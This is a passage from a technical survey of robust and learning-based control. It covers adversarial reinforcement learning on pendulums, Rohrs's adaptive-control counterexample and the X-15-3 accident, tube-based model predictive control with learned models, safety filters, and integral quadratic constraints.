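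In Lee and Lee's own method, the adversary maximises the accumulated cost divided by the accumulated squared disturbance, a ratio modelled on the H-infinity norm. The adversary then gains from a larger disturbance only if the cost rises proportionally faster than the squared disturbance. This replaces the fixed penalty weight γ² with one that adjusts during training.

After training they removed every adversary and applied either a constant sideways force or a changed set of masses. These are the average costs on the single pendulum, where lower is better:

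| Training | No change | Constant force of 6 | Worst mass combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.61 | 28.8 | 19.4 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.6 | 11.8 |
| Random force | 1.45 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| Alternating adversary | 0.59 | 28.5 | 21.9 |
| Cost-to-disturbance ratio | 1.91 | 34.1 | 16.7 |

Domain randomisation did best on changed masses, since its training range covered the whole test grid. It was the worst of the five under a force, which its training had not included. Training with the alternating adversary gave nearly the same results as plain training, even on the force test, though the test force of 6 was well beyond the adversary's training cap of 2.5. The ranking is uncertain because costs varied widely between seeds, and most of the gaps between the ratio method and its best competitor were within that variation.

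The double pendulum is harder to balance, and a fall ends the trial with a penalty. Here the ratio method had the lowest cost at every force level. At a force of 4, its policies fell in 8 percent of trials, compared with at least 54 percent for the methods in the main comparison. At a force of 6, just above the training cap of 5, they fell in 78 percent of trials, and the method's lead over the alternating adversary was only marginally significant.

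Two other results on the double pendulum are evidence against learned adversaries as a general remedy. Training with random forces, which needs no second network, beat the alternating adversary at forces up to 2 and on eight of the nine mass combinations. On the ninth, which had a heavy upper link and a light lower one, the two adversarial methods trained with forces had some of the highest costs, 6.2 and 6.8. The lowest cost, 1.7, came from a method in which an adversary replaced the agent's action a tenth of the time.

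So adversarial training did not transfer reliably to other kinds of disturbance. The evidence is narrow because both tasks are simulated pendulums with a single control input. Lee and Lee also point out that a fixed force is not a worst-case test and that their ratio gives no formal H-infinity guarantee. The ratio compares the cost with one adversary's disturbance, whereas the H-infinity norm takes the maximum over all disturbances.

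### A proof and a search that found nothing

For the one-state plant, the certificate 3.10 covers every disturbance, even one chosen by an adversary that knows the controller and the state exactly and follows a nonlinear strategy.

A learned adversary provides something closer to the lower bound on mu. Any failure it causes is real, at least in the simulator, but a better adversary might cause failures that it missed. For example, the controller u = −3.10x has a worst-case amplification of 1.55, reached by very slow disturbances. An adversary that tried only disturbances near 5 radians per second would measure about 0.60, and its results would give no sign of the larger value.

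Neural adversaries have similar limits. They can disturb the system only where the researcher allows and only up to the cap. Their training can also settle on a mediocre attack. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) tested for this by freezing each trained policy and training new adversaries against it from ten random seeds. Policies trained against a single adversary were relatively robust to simple noise in their actions, but they did worse against the new adversaries than policies trained against a group. Robustness to noise was therefore a poor guide to how a policy would perform against an opponent trained to beat it.

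The proof applies only to a linear plant whose state the controller measures exactly, so it does not cover a robot whose feet strike the ground. For such machines, searching for disturbances that cause failure may be the only test available. The result holds only for the forces, contact points and training runs that the researchers tried, and more restarts or a different kind of disturbance could still reveal a failure.

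## Adaptive controllers: Rohrs's simulations and the X-15 accident of 1967

An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs, based on its errors. These were the field's first learning controllers. Fradkov and Polyak recount in *Adaptive and Robust Control in the USSR* that Soviet researchers of the 1960s worked on adaptation and machine learning together. By about 1980 theorists had proved that several adaptive schemes were stable, but within a few years simulations had shown how little those proofs covered.

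### The update rule and its proof

Take a plant with one state,

dy/dt = −ay + bu,

where the designer knows that b is positive but knows neither a nor b. The plant should follow a command r in the same way as a reference model, dy_m/dt = −cy_m + cr, which the designer chooses. The controller is u = hr − ky. If a and b were known, the right gains would be k\* = (c − a)/b and h\* = c/b. Without them, the controller starts from a guess and corrects it using the error e = y − y_m:

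dk/dt = γye, dh/dt = −γre.

The number γ sets how fast the controller adjusts k. If the output is positive and too large, k rises and the feedback pushes the output down harder.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function that combines the tracking error with the errors in the two gains:

V = e² + (b/γ)[(k − k\*)² + (h − h\*)²].

Differentiating V and inserting the update rule cancels every term that contains an unknown gain error, leaving dV/dt = −2ce². V therefore never increases, both gains stay bounded, and for a bounded command the tracking error converges to zero. The gains need not reach k\* and h\*, because they stop changing once e is zero.

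This certificate holds for every value of a and every positive b, a far larger range than a robust controller could tolerate. But it covers only plants with one state and no disturbance. The proofs for larger plants were limited too, because they required the designer to know an upper bound on the number of poles and exactly how many more poles than zeros the plant had. The second requirement amounts to assuming that, with the right gains, the loop's phase never shifts by more than 90 degrees. Models predict phase least reliably at high frequencies, so no designer can be certain that a real machine meets this requirement.

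### Rohrs's counterexample

In his 1982 doctoral thesis at MIT, Charles Rohrs examined what happens without it. He presented the results that year, with co-authors including Valavani, Athans and Stein, in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. Two readers found errors in the simulations, so the numbers here come from the corrected journal version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985).

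The designer believes that the plant is 2/(s + 1). The true plant is

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The second factor has a well-damped pair of poles about fifteen times faster than the modelled pole. It equals 1 at zero frequency and has little effect on slow signals. The reference model is 3/(s + 3), so the ideal gains for the assumed plant are k = 1 and h = 1.5. The simulations start at k = 0.65 and h = 1.14, with γ = 1.

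If k is held fixed, the assumed plant is stable however large k becomes. The true closed loop has the polynomial

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k,

which is stable only for k below 17.0. At that limit it oscillates at √259, or 16.1 radians per second. The starting gain is therefore very safe, with a margin of 28 decibels. The table lists the published runs:

| Command r | Disturbance added to the output | Result | Length of plot |
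|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable | 20 s |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | stable | 20 s |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable | 72 s |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | gains drift, then unstable | 560 s |
| 0 | constant 3 | gain drifts, then unstable | 1,120 s |

Both kinds of failure come from the update rule, which multiplies two signals and integrates the product. When the error and the output contain sine waves of the same frequency, their product usually has a constant part, and the integral of that part grows for as long as the sine waves last.

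In the first run, the fast poles delayed a sine wave of 16.1 radians per second by half a cycle (180 degrees), so the correction had the wrong sign and reinforced the wave. The update rule kept strengthening the correction, and the loop became unstable even though the gains were still well within the range that is safe when they are held fixed. In the second run, at 8 radians per second, the lag was only 133 degrees and the loop stayed stable.

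The last run shows the drift most simply. The command is zero, so the model's output is zero and the error equals the measured output. The update rule becomes dk/dt = e², which can't be negative, so k can only rise. For a slowly changing k the measured output settles at 3/(1 + 2k), which gives

dk/dt = 9/(1 + 2k)².

Starting from 0.65, k reaches 17 after about 800 seconds. Until then the measured output keeps shrinking, so an operator watching it would think the controller was improving. A disturbance a tenth as large would take a hundred times as long, about 22 hours, because the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's size, as Rohrs and colleagues also state. With a constant command of 2, k and h rise together, so their effects on the steady output cancel and the tracking still looks good.

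When the second factor is 100/(s² + 8s + 100), which is slower and less damped, the gain can drift less before the loop becomes unstable. The loop loses stability at k = 4.4, and a disturbance of 0.1 sin 8t destabilised it in about the time that 0.5 sin 8t had taken with the earlier factor.

Because disturbances change the gains, even a bounded one can destabilise an adaptive loop, unlike a fixed linear loop.

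### Replies to the example

The first run is the easiest to criticise. Its command requires the plant to move five times faster than the reference model can follow, at exactly the frequency where the true loop is weakest. Rohrs and colleagues acknowledged that they chose the command's large amplitude to produce the failure within a reasonable simulation time, and that a designer could avoid this failure by restricting the commands. But a designer cannot restrict disturbances this way. Filtering the error does not help, since it only lowers the dangerous frequency.

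Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, gave a different diagnosis in a reply that the journal printed after the paper. A constant command can determine only one parameter, but the controller adjusts two. In the example, every pair of gains with h − k = 1/2 gives the correct steady output, so even a tiny disturbance can make the gains drift along this line. Åström's remedy is persistent excitation, a command varied enough to determine all the parameters. A large enough low-frequency sine wave would work here. If the command may not vary enough, the controller can switch adaptation off, which Åström called an application of the rule "don't fit a model to bad data", or add its own test signals.

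The idea of test signals goes back to Alexander Feldbaum's "dual control" of 1960, in which the input both steers the plant and reveals its parameters. Feldbaum could not write down the best compromise between steering and learning, even for a problem with one unknown number.

Rohrs and colleagues accepted that excitation helps but doubted that it was enough. Excitation lets the ideal loop tolerate model error and disturbance, though perhaps only in extremely small amounts. It must also be strong at low frequencies, because the fast sine waves that destabilised the example would count as excitation in the usual sense.

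In an earlier version of the paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that the existing adaptive algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other methods. They softened this conclusion in the 1985 version, accepting the algorithms where a stable backup controller or another "safety net" was available.

### Repairs to the update rule

A timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) shows a series of modifications following Rohrs's example. Four of them change the update rule, and the run with the constant disturbance of 3 shows what each does. The table uses illustrative settings and the formula for slow drift:

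| Repair | Change to the rule for k | Where k ends | What the designer must know or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | no update while the error is below 0.5 | 2.5 | a bound on the error that disturbances cause |
| Leakage | subtract 0.01k from the rate | 5.8 | some tracking error even without disturbances |
| Projection | stop k at 5 | 5 | a range that contains a good gain and no dangerous ones |
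| Normalisation | divide the rate by 1 + e² | still drifts past 17 | a bound on unmodelled dynamics relative to the signals |

Leakage keeps the gains finite without requiring a bound on the disturbance, but the leak must be strong enough, here above about 0.0004, to hold them below the dangerous value. Leakage also lets the gains decay during quiet periods. If the plant is unstable without control, k decays until the output starts to grow and the controller has to adapt again.

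Normalisation limits how fast large signals can change the gains, which helps against failures like the one in the first run. It does almost nothing against slow drift, delaying the 800-second failure by about 16 seconds, so designers combine it with one of the other repairs.

To use projection, the designer must know that a feedback gain of 17 is dangerous and a gain of 5 is not. The assumed model 2/(s + 1) doesn't contain this information, so it has to come from a bound on the neglected dynamics, which H-infinity design also requires. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues) proves that a smooth form of projection makes an adaptive loop robust to unmodelled dynamics, provided the plant is linear and does not change over time, and sensors measure its whole state.

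Athans later worked with Rosa, Shamma and colleagues on a scheme close to the safety net of the 1985 paper. In *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, the adaptive law only proposes a controller, and a separate algorithm decides from that controller's recent record whether the loop may use it.

### The loss of X-15-3

An adaptive controller had already been involved in a fatal accident when theorists were writing their proofs. The X-15 was an American rocket plane that made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft, X-15-3, carried Honeywell's MH-96, an adaptive system originally intended for another space plane.

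Instead of the update rule above, the MH-96 used one variable gain for each axis, which multiplied the difference between the desired and measured rates of rotation, according to *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008). A filter picked out the part of the control signal at the frequencies where instability would first appear. The system raised the gain while that part stayed below a set threshold and lowered the gain when that part exceeded it. The gain therefore stayed close to the value at which the loop would start to oscillate. Engineers working to the military standard of 1975 would have kept it at half that value.

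The design worked well for years. Pilots generally rated X-15-3 as good as or better than the two aircraft with fixed gains, especially during re-entry, when the air density changes quickly. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers 65 flights and reports high reliability and a nearly constant response. It also reports trouble during development when the control surfaces were moving as fast as they could.

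On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams took X-15-3 to 266,000 feet. At about 85,000 feet on the way up there was an electrical disturbance, which NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces to an experiment on board. The aircraft's heading drifted, and at the top of the climb the nose pointed 15 degrees right of the flight path. The drift continued until the aircraft was flying sideways, and it entered a spin near Mach 5. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was upside down in a dive at Mach 4.7. The MH-96 then went into a limit cycle, a sustained oscillation, which prevented further recovery. According to the timeline in Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the control surfaces were moving at 26 degrees per second, and the aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began, killing Adams.

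So the adaptive system did not cause the aircraft's initial deviation from its course, but it oscillated while recovery still seemed possible. The reason Adams did not correct the heading is less certain. A history published by NASA (2015) says the electrical trouble made his flight instruments unreliable and "may have disoriented him". The accident board recommended a heading display in the control room and medical screening of pilots for vertigo, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. Both recommendations address the loss of heading rather than the gain system.

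NASA re-examined the accident decades later. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace flight accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, reconstructed the flight data and simulated the MH-96. They attribute the accident to failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments that together shaped the pilot's decisions, and to oversights in the cockpit display design.

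### The reanalysis by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky

In 2008, Dydek and colleagues examined whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. They built a nonlinear simulation of the X-15 and the MH-96, working from radio transcripts because they had no recorded data from the flight. To represent the electrical disturbance, they cut the effectiveness of the right-hand control surface by 80 percent, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted to a heading error of about 15 degrees, departed from its path near the peak, and dived in a rapid roll. The adaptive gain also oscillated. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking that preceded the real drift, or Adams's recovery from the spin.

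Their replacement controller combined a set of optimal regulators for different flight conditions with an adaptive term. It calculated how much of the error came from control surfaces reaching their limits and did not adapt to that part. In the simulation, it completed the manoeuvre despite the same failure. They concluded that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller.

The simulation doesn't support so strong a claim. The 80 percent loss is an assumption chosen to stand in for an electrical fault, and a different fault could produce a similar path. The main uncertainty in the new controller's equations is an unknown loss of control effectiveness, so the test used the kind of failure the design anticipated. The simulated pilot was a simple controller following the planned path, so it could not become disoriented. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) are more careful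 in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, writing that the interaction of controller and aircraft "might have led" to the crash. Engineers did not abandon adaptive control, and the adaptive system planned for NASA's Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15's.

### A small-gain limit on online learning

Machine-learning researchers have since developed controllers that learn to cancel disturbances as they occur, with guarantees that depend on an accurate plant model. Lai and Seiler, in *Robust Online Convex Optimization for Disturbance Rejection*, studied one of them. Its control law is

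u = −Kx + Mŵ,

where K is a fixed gain, ŵ is an estimate of the latest disturbance and M is a coefficient that gradient descent updates at every step. (The general version uses several past estimates, each with its own coefficient.) The controller computes ŵ by subtracting the model's prediction from the measured state. If the model is exact, ŵ is exactly the disturbance. If it is not, part of the controller's own action appears in ŵ, and the learned term responds to it. Learning thus creates a second feedback loop, much as a wrong actuator gain does in LQG control.

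Lai and Seiler's example is a one-state plant whose actuator model has an error that grows with frequency. The fixed gain alone stabilises both the model and the true plant. With learning switched on, the loop is stable on the model but unstable on the true plant.

Their repair treats the learned term as one more unknown block beside the model error and applies the small-gain theorem, with scaling, to both. This gives a number β such that the loop is provably stable as long as the size of M stays below β. After each learning step, the controller checks M and scales it down if it is too large. This is a form of parameter projection in which the limit comes from the uncertainty set. The proof allows M to change in any way within the limit, so stability does not depend on whether the learning goes well.

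In the example the certified limit is 1.063. Lai and Seiler tried different limits on 100 plants drawn at random from the uncertainty set. Loosening the limit improved performance until some of the plants became unstable. This happened above 1.063, so they judged the certified limit somewhat conservative. One run with a limit of 1.5 stayed stable with the original model error, but the certificate does not cover that limit. The certificate became more conservative when the controller used five past estimates instead of one, because the test does not depend on the number of estimates.

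## Tube-based model predictive control with learned models

Many machines have hard limits, such as a motor's maximum torque or the edge of a road lane. Unlike a fixed linear law such as u = −Kx, model predictive control accounts for these limits by solving a constrained optimisation problem at every time step. Because it handles limits systematically, Raković counts it among the few modern techniques that have changed engineering practice (*Robust Model Predictive Control*, 2016). Its tube-based version guarantees that bounded disturbances never push the system past its limits, and researchers have since built learned models into it.

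### Why replanning is not enough

At each step the controller measures the state and uses the model to choose the sequence of N inputs that minimises the total predicted cost while keeping every predicted state and input within its limits. It applies only the first input, then repeats the process at the next step.

Replanning corrects many errors, but it cannot help once no acceptable plan exists. Take a plant that doubles its state at every step,

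x⁺ = 2x + u,

where x⁺ is the next state. The state must stay between −1 and 1 and the input between −0.5 and 0.5. A planner that looks one step ahead will accept a move to 0.7. From there, the strongest correction leads to 0.9, and the one after that to 1.3. Any state above 0.5 is already lost, because the input can no longer offset the doubling.

The usual remedy is to require every planned trajectory to end in a terminal set, a region where the controller can hold the plant indefinitely. Here the set runs from −0.5 to 0.5. With an exact model, this requirement keeps the plant within its limits forever. But if a disturbance moves the plant from rest at 0.5 to 0.6, it can't return to the set.

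The planner therefore has to allow for disturbances in advance. If it chooses one fixed sequence of inputs to work for all of them, the uncertainty accumulates. For example, if the plant is x⁺ = x + u + w and the disturbance w has magnitude at most 0.1, the predicted state is uncertain by up to 0.1 after one step and up to 1 after ten. Ideally, the planner would prepare a separate response to every possible disturbance, but this is intractable. Even with only the two extreme disturbances at each step, a 20-step plan has about a million branches.

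### The tube

Mayne, Seron and Raković published a compromise in 2005 that became a standard method. The planner works with a nominal state z, which follows the model without disturbances, and chooses nominal inputs v:

z⁺ = Az + Bv.

The real plant receives the nominal input plus a fixed feedback on its deviation from the plan:

u = v + K(x − z).

Subtracting the two models gives the equation for the deviation e = x − z, which does not depend on the plan:

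e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w.

Before the controller runs, the designer finds a set S such that if the deviation e is in S, the next deviation is also in S for every allowed w. The real state then stays within S of the plan at every step, and the copies of S centered on the planned states form the tube. The designer tightens the limits on z by the size of S and the limits on v by the size of KS, the set of feedback corrections that deviations in S can require.

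Suppose the plant is x⁺ = x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, and the feedback adds −0.5e to the planned input, where e is the state's deviation from the plan. Then e⁺ = 0.5e + w. If S has half-width r, the largest possible next deviation is 0.5r + 0.1, and setting this equal to r gives r = 0.2. The feedback then uses at most 0.1 of the input. With a state limit of 1 and an input limit of 0.5, the plan must therefore keep its state within 0.8 and its input within 0.4. Halving the disturbance bound to 0.05 halves the tube's half-width to 0.1, and the limits on the plan become 0.9 and 0.45.

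The gain affects how much room the planner has:

| Feedback on the deviation | Half-width of the tube | Limit on the planned state | Limit on the planned input |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| −1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| −1.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A gain of −1 cancels each disturbance one step later and leaves the most room. With noisy sensors, it would also pass more noise to the actuator.

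### The argument that a plan always remains

The guarantee holds because the controller can reuse the plan from the previous step. Suppose it has a plan z₀, z₁, …, z_N that meets the tightened limits and ends in the terminal set, and that the real state lies within S of z₀. After the controller applies its input, the next real state lies within S of z₁, whatever the disturbance. The rest of the old plan, z₁ to z_N, still meets the tightened limits. From z_N, an allowed move keeps the plan in the terminal set, so adding that move gives a complete plan for the new state. The optimiser may find a better plan, but this one is already available. The same argument applies at every later step, so the optimisation problem always has a solution and the limits always hold.

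Mayne, Seron and Raković also let the optimiser choose the starting point z₀ anywhere within S of the measured state. The value of the plan's objective function then falls at every step until the plan reaches its target. The real state ends up inside the tube around the target but doesn't settle at the target itself. Each step requires solving a quadratic program about as hard as the one in ordinary predictive control.

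The tube can take up a lot of the room within the limits. Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, replaced the fixed gain with a piecewise linear feedback, which narrows the tube. Their example has two states with upper limits of 1.85 and 2, an input limit of 2.4, and disturbances of up to 0.5 on each state. Even the narrower tube takes up half of each state limit and reduces the planner's input limit to about 1.5.

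### A safety model and a performance model

A real plant differs from its linear model by an unknown function g(x, u). Tube control accounts for this error if the designer treats it as a disturbance and knows a bound on it. A better model would reduce the error, which is a reason to learn g from data.

Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, use the learned model only to improve performance. Their controller feeds the same planned inputs to two models. The optimiser minimises the cost predicted by the learned model, while the predictions of the original linear model, which has a fixed error bound, must satisfy the tightened limits. The proof that there will always be a plan satisfying these limits uses only the linear model, so it holds for any learned model. A bad learned model makes the machine perform poorly but cannot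 take it past its limits. The feedback gain K on the deviation is also fixed, so learning cannot raise it until the loop becomes unstable, as happened in Rohrs's adaptive controllers.

Another reason to keep the learned model out of the limits is that including it could enlarge the tube. Suppose that g and the learned correction are each at most 0.1. If nothing more is known, the learned model could be wrong by 0.2, twice as much as the linear model, and the tube in the example would double to 0.4.

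Aswani and colleagues begin each plan at the measured state, so their tube starts with zero width and widens with each predicted step. In the example, its half-width is 0.1 after one step, 0.15 after two, and approaches 0.2. They prove that if the inputs excite the system enough, the controller converges to one that uses the true dynamics.

This convergence concerns the cost. The tube keeps its initial width, and the safety proof still needs the bound on g. Aswani and colleagues argue that this requirement is not restrictive, because every continuous function is bounded on a bounded region, and suggest estimating the bound from the errors left after fitting the model. But continuity guarantees that a bound exists without giving its value, and the fitting errors cover only the conditions in the data.

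### Bounds that shrink with data

To gain room as well as performance, the controller has to learn the bound itself. Suppose the disturbance of up to 0.1 combines an unknown constant push of up to 0.08 with random noise of up to 0.02. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of 100 independent measurements is within about 0.005 of the push with at least 95 percent probability. The planner can then include the estimated push in its model and guard only against the remaining 0.025, which narrows the tube from 0.2 to 0.05. More data cannot narrow it below 0.04, the width the noise alone requires.

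Unlike the old guarantee, the new one has up to a 5 percent chance of failing and assumes that the push is constant. If the push varies with the state, measurements at one state give little information about the push at another unless the designer assumes something about how quickly it can change.

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, make that assumption precise. They model g with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a function's value at every point, μ, together with a standard deviation σ. The standard deviation is small near the data and large far from it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function satisfies

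|g − μ| ≤ βσ

everywhere at once, where

β = B + 4λ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

Here λ is the size of the measurement noise, and γ measures how much one could learn about the function from the data. B is an assumed limit on the function's complexity, measured by a norm that is larger for functions that vary sharply. Requiring more certainty increases the bound only slightly, because δ enters only through the square root of a logarithm. B enters directly, and it cannot be confirmed from the data, because a function may look smooth at every measured point and still have a spike between two of them.

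Koller and colleagues' controller uses this bound to predict a sequence of ellipsoids that contain the future state. Every plan must end in a known safe region, where a backup controller can keep the plant. If the optimiser finds no new plan, the controller follows the old one to its end and then switches to the backup. They prove that the plant stays within its limits throughout operation with probability at least 1 − δ, a guarantee that applies to the whole run rather than to each step separately.

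They tested the method on a simulated pendulum, where the controller had to explore without letting the pendulum fall. The prior model had too low a mass and no friction, and learning started from 25 measurements in the safe region. Planning four steps ahead gave the best exploration. With one step, the controller could go only slightly outside the safe region, while with five, the predicted uncertainty grew so large that the controller became too cautious.

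The simulation does not fully test the theory. Koller and colleagues set β to 2 because the theoretical value can be too conservative, so the theorem doesn't apply to their runs. They also derived the safe region from the true pendulum's dynamics, which the designer of a partly unknown machine would not have.

*Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) simulates an unstable plant with two states and random disturbances of up to 0.1. The state stayed inside the tube and met every limit in the one simulated run, which is weak evidence about how often the guarantee holds.

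### Safety filters

A predictive controller can also supervise another controller. In *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) let a learning algorithm propose an input and then check whether a tube-like plan to a safe region would still exist after that input. If so, the input goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the supervising controller applies the closest input for which such a plan exists. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) extends the idea to nonlinear systems.

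In the example with disturbances of up to 0.1, suppose the state is 0.75 and the learner proposes an input of 0.3. The state would move to 1.05 even without a disturbance. The filter reduces the input to 0.15, which moves the state to 0.9 and leaves exactly enough room for the worst disturbance. The filter would leave a proposed input of 0.1 unchanged.

The learner can be a neural network that nobody can analyse, because the proof covers only the filter. However, the filter enforces only the limits that the designer specified, and it can hinder the learner by often overriding its actions. It also needs the same model and error bound as tube control.

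### How much data a regulator needs

How wide should the margin for model error be once the model comes from data? The linear-quadratic regulator is the simplest place to study this, because it has no hard limits and its optimal cost is known. Matni, in *What do we know about learning and the Linear Quadratic Regulator?*, presents an answer that he worked out with Sarah Dean, Horia Mania, Benjamin Recht and Stephen Tu:

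1. Run N experiments with random inputs.
2. Fit the matrices A and B to the results by least squares.
3. Bound the error in each matrix, either from statistical theory or by bootstrapping, which refits the model to resampled data.
4. Design a controller that works for every pair of matrices within the bounds.

With probability at least 1 − δ, and for large enough N, the controller stabilises the true plant. Its cost exceeds the optimum by a fraction of at most

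C √((n + p) log(1/δ) / N),

where n is the number of states, p the number of inputs, and C depends on the plant, the cost and the length of the experiments. Halving this bound takes four times as many experiments. A plant with twice as many states and inputs needs twice as many experiments if C stays the same.

The test case is a model of server cooling in which temperature deviations grow by 1 percent per step and spread to neighbouring servers. About 10 percent of the time, a naive design, which treats the estimated matrices as exact, produced an unstable controller that would let the servers overheat.

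Mania, Tu and Recht showed in 2019 that the naive design can be the better choice when the errors are small. Its excess cost is proportional to the square of the estimation error, because the cost is flat near its minimum and a small error in the gain raises it very little. The bound for the robust design is proportional to the error itself. With N samples, the naive design's excess cost falls as 1/N, compared with 1/√N for the robust bound.

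The one-state plant from the earlier sections, dx/dt = ax + u + w, shows both regimes. Let the true a be 1 and suppose the designer knows everything else. The naive design is the ordinary regulator for the estimated a. The cautious one is the risk-sensitive controller with θ = 0.25, which is guaranteed to tolerate errors of up to 0.5. The table gives each controller's average cost on the true plant, relative to the optimum:

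| Estimate of a | Naive design | Cautious design |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +0.1% | +3.4% |
| 0.9 | +0.5% | +2.3% |
| 0.5 | +21% | +3.6% |
| 0.1 | +338% | +88% |
| 0 | not stable | +212% |

For errors of 0.1 or less, caution hurts performance more than the error does. At an error of 0.5, the naive design is much worse, and at an error of 1 it fails completely. The 2019 result therefore does not contradict the cooling example. Ignoring the error helps only once the designer has enough data to know that it is small, which still requires an error bound. The two theorems also compare upper bounds on control cost, so they do not prove that a robust design is worse on every plant with small errors.

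### Two hardware tests

A predictive controller must finish its computation before the next input is due, which is harder with a learned model. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) describes a controller for a power tool that tightens bolts with a spring-driven hammer. The controller must keep the hammer from travelling more than 0.012 metres. It uses a Gaussian process to correct the model and a neural network to imitate the predictive controller, because the network is much faster than an optimiser. An embedded microcontroller ran the whole procedure, including state estimation, 1,000 times a second.

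On the real tool, the hammer stayed within its limit. This is weak evidence of safety, because the resistance was moderate and a simple speed controller, which had exceeded the limit in simulation, also stayed within it. The hardware results also showed a steady offset from the target, probably because the simulator used for training did not match the tool exactly. The tube proof would not cover this controller in any case, since a network that imitates an optimiser can produce a control input that the optimiser would have ruled out.

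*Exploiting Differential Flatness for Efficient Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports flights in which a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, had to follow a path that a constraint partly blocked. The drone respected the constraint throughout, but its tracking errors were larger than in simulation, as were those of the comparison controllers. The Gaussian processes had learned only from simulated data, so their uncertainty estimates did not measure the difference between the simulator and the real drone. The flights succeeded without a verified bound on that difference.

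### When the assumed bound is wrong

Suppose that in the example, the designer assumed disturbances of at most 0.1, but the real ones reach 0.15. The plan holds the nominal state at 0.8, the edge of its tightened limit. If the deviation is small, a single disturbance of 0.15 leaves it inside the tube. If the disturbance continues, the deviation grows to 0.15, then to 0.225, and settles at 0.3. The real state passes its limit of 1 on the second step and ends at 1.1.

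At the same moment, the optimiser stops finding a solution. The real state is now 1.025, and a new plan would have to start within 0.2 of it, at 0.825 or above, but the tightened limit forbids any plan from starting above 0.8. Continuing with the old plan, as Koller and colleagues do when the optimiser fails, gives no protection here, because the proof for the old plan used the same wrong bound.

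How much this matters depends on the plant. In this example, the violation is at most 0.1 and ends when the disturbance does. For the plant that doubles its state at each step, the safe region under disturbances of up to 0.1 runs from −0.4 to 0.4. A steady push of 0.15 takes the state from 0.4 to 0.45, then 0.55, 0.75 and 1.15, even if the controller applies its strongest correction every time. Once the state passes 0.5, it keeps growing even if the disturbance stops.

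Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, acknowledge that minor deviations from the assumed model can make a safety filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that lets the planner exceed the limits at a penalty. This problem always has a solution, and its solutions steer the plant back to states where the original filter works. In the first example, this would bring the state back below 1 once the push ended. It would not work for the doubling plant after the state has passed 0.5, because no input can bring that state back.

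If the sensors measure the whole state, the controller can also check the bound while it runs by subtracting the model's prediction from each measurement. Any result above 0.1 proves the assumption wrong. In the first example, the first push of 0.15 reveals the error while the state is still at 0.95. A controller that then widened its tube to 0.3 would still find a valid plan, starting at 0.7. The check cannot show whether the next push will be larger than 0.15.

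## Integral quadratic constraints applied to optimisation algorithms and neural networks

Tube control bounds the size of the unknown part of a plant, but such a bound can be too crude. A saturating amplifier, for example, may have any gain between 0 and 1 but never a negative one. A proof that uses this fact can certify more loops than one that assumes only that the gain's magnitude is at most 1. Integral quadratic constraints (IQCs) are a general way to include such facts in a stability proof. The original idea was Vladimir Yakubovich's. Megretski and Rantzer turned it into a unified method in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints, Part I* (1995), and the method became standard after their 1997 journal paper. Researchers have since applied it to optimisation algorithms and neural networks.

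### The theorem of Megretski and Rantzer

Let Δ be the troublesome component, with input v and output w, and let z(jω) stack the frequency content of v above that of w. Δ satisfies the IQC defined by a matrix Π(jω) if

∫ z(jω)\* Π(jω) z(jω) dω ≥ 0

for every input v of finite energy. With 1 and −1 on the diagonal of Π and zeros elsewhere, the inequality means that the output never has more energy than the input, which is the assumption behind the small-gain theorem. Putting the scales D into Π gives the upper bound on mu for structured errors, and off-diagonal terms give the G matrices for real parameters. An engineer who knows several facts about a component can add their inequalities together, each with a non-negative weight.

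The rest of the loop is a stable linear system G, which turns w back into v. The theorem guarantees that the loop is stable under three conditions:

1. For every τ between 0 and 1, the loop equations with τΔ in place of Δ have a unique solution.
2. For every such τ, τΔ satisfies the IQC.
3. For some ε > 0 and at every frequency, [G; I]\* Π [G; I] ≤ −εI, where [G; I] is G stacked above the identity.

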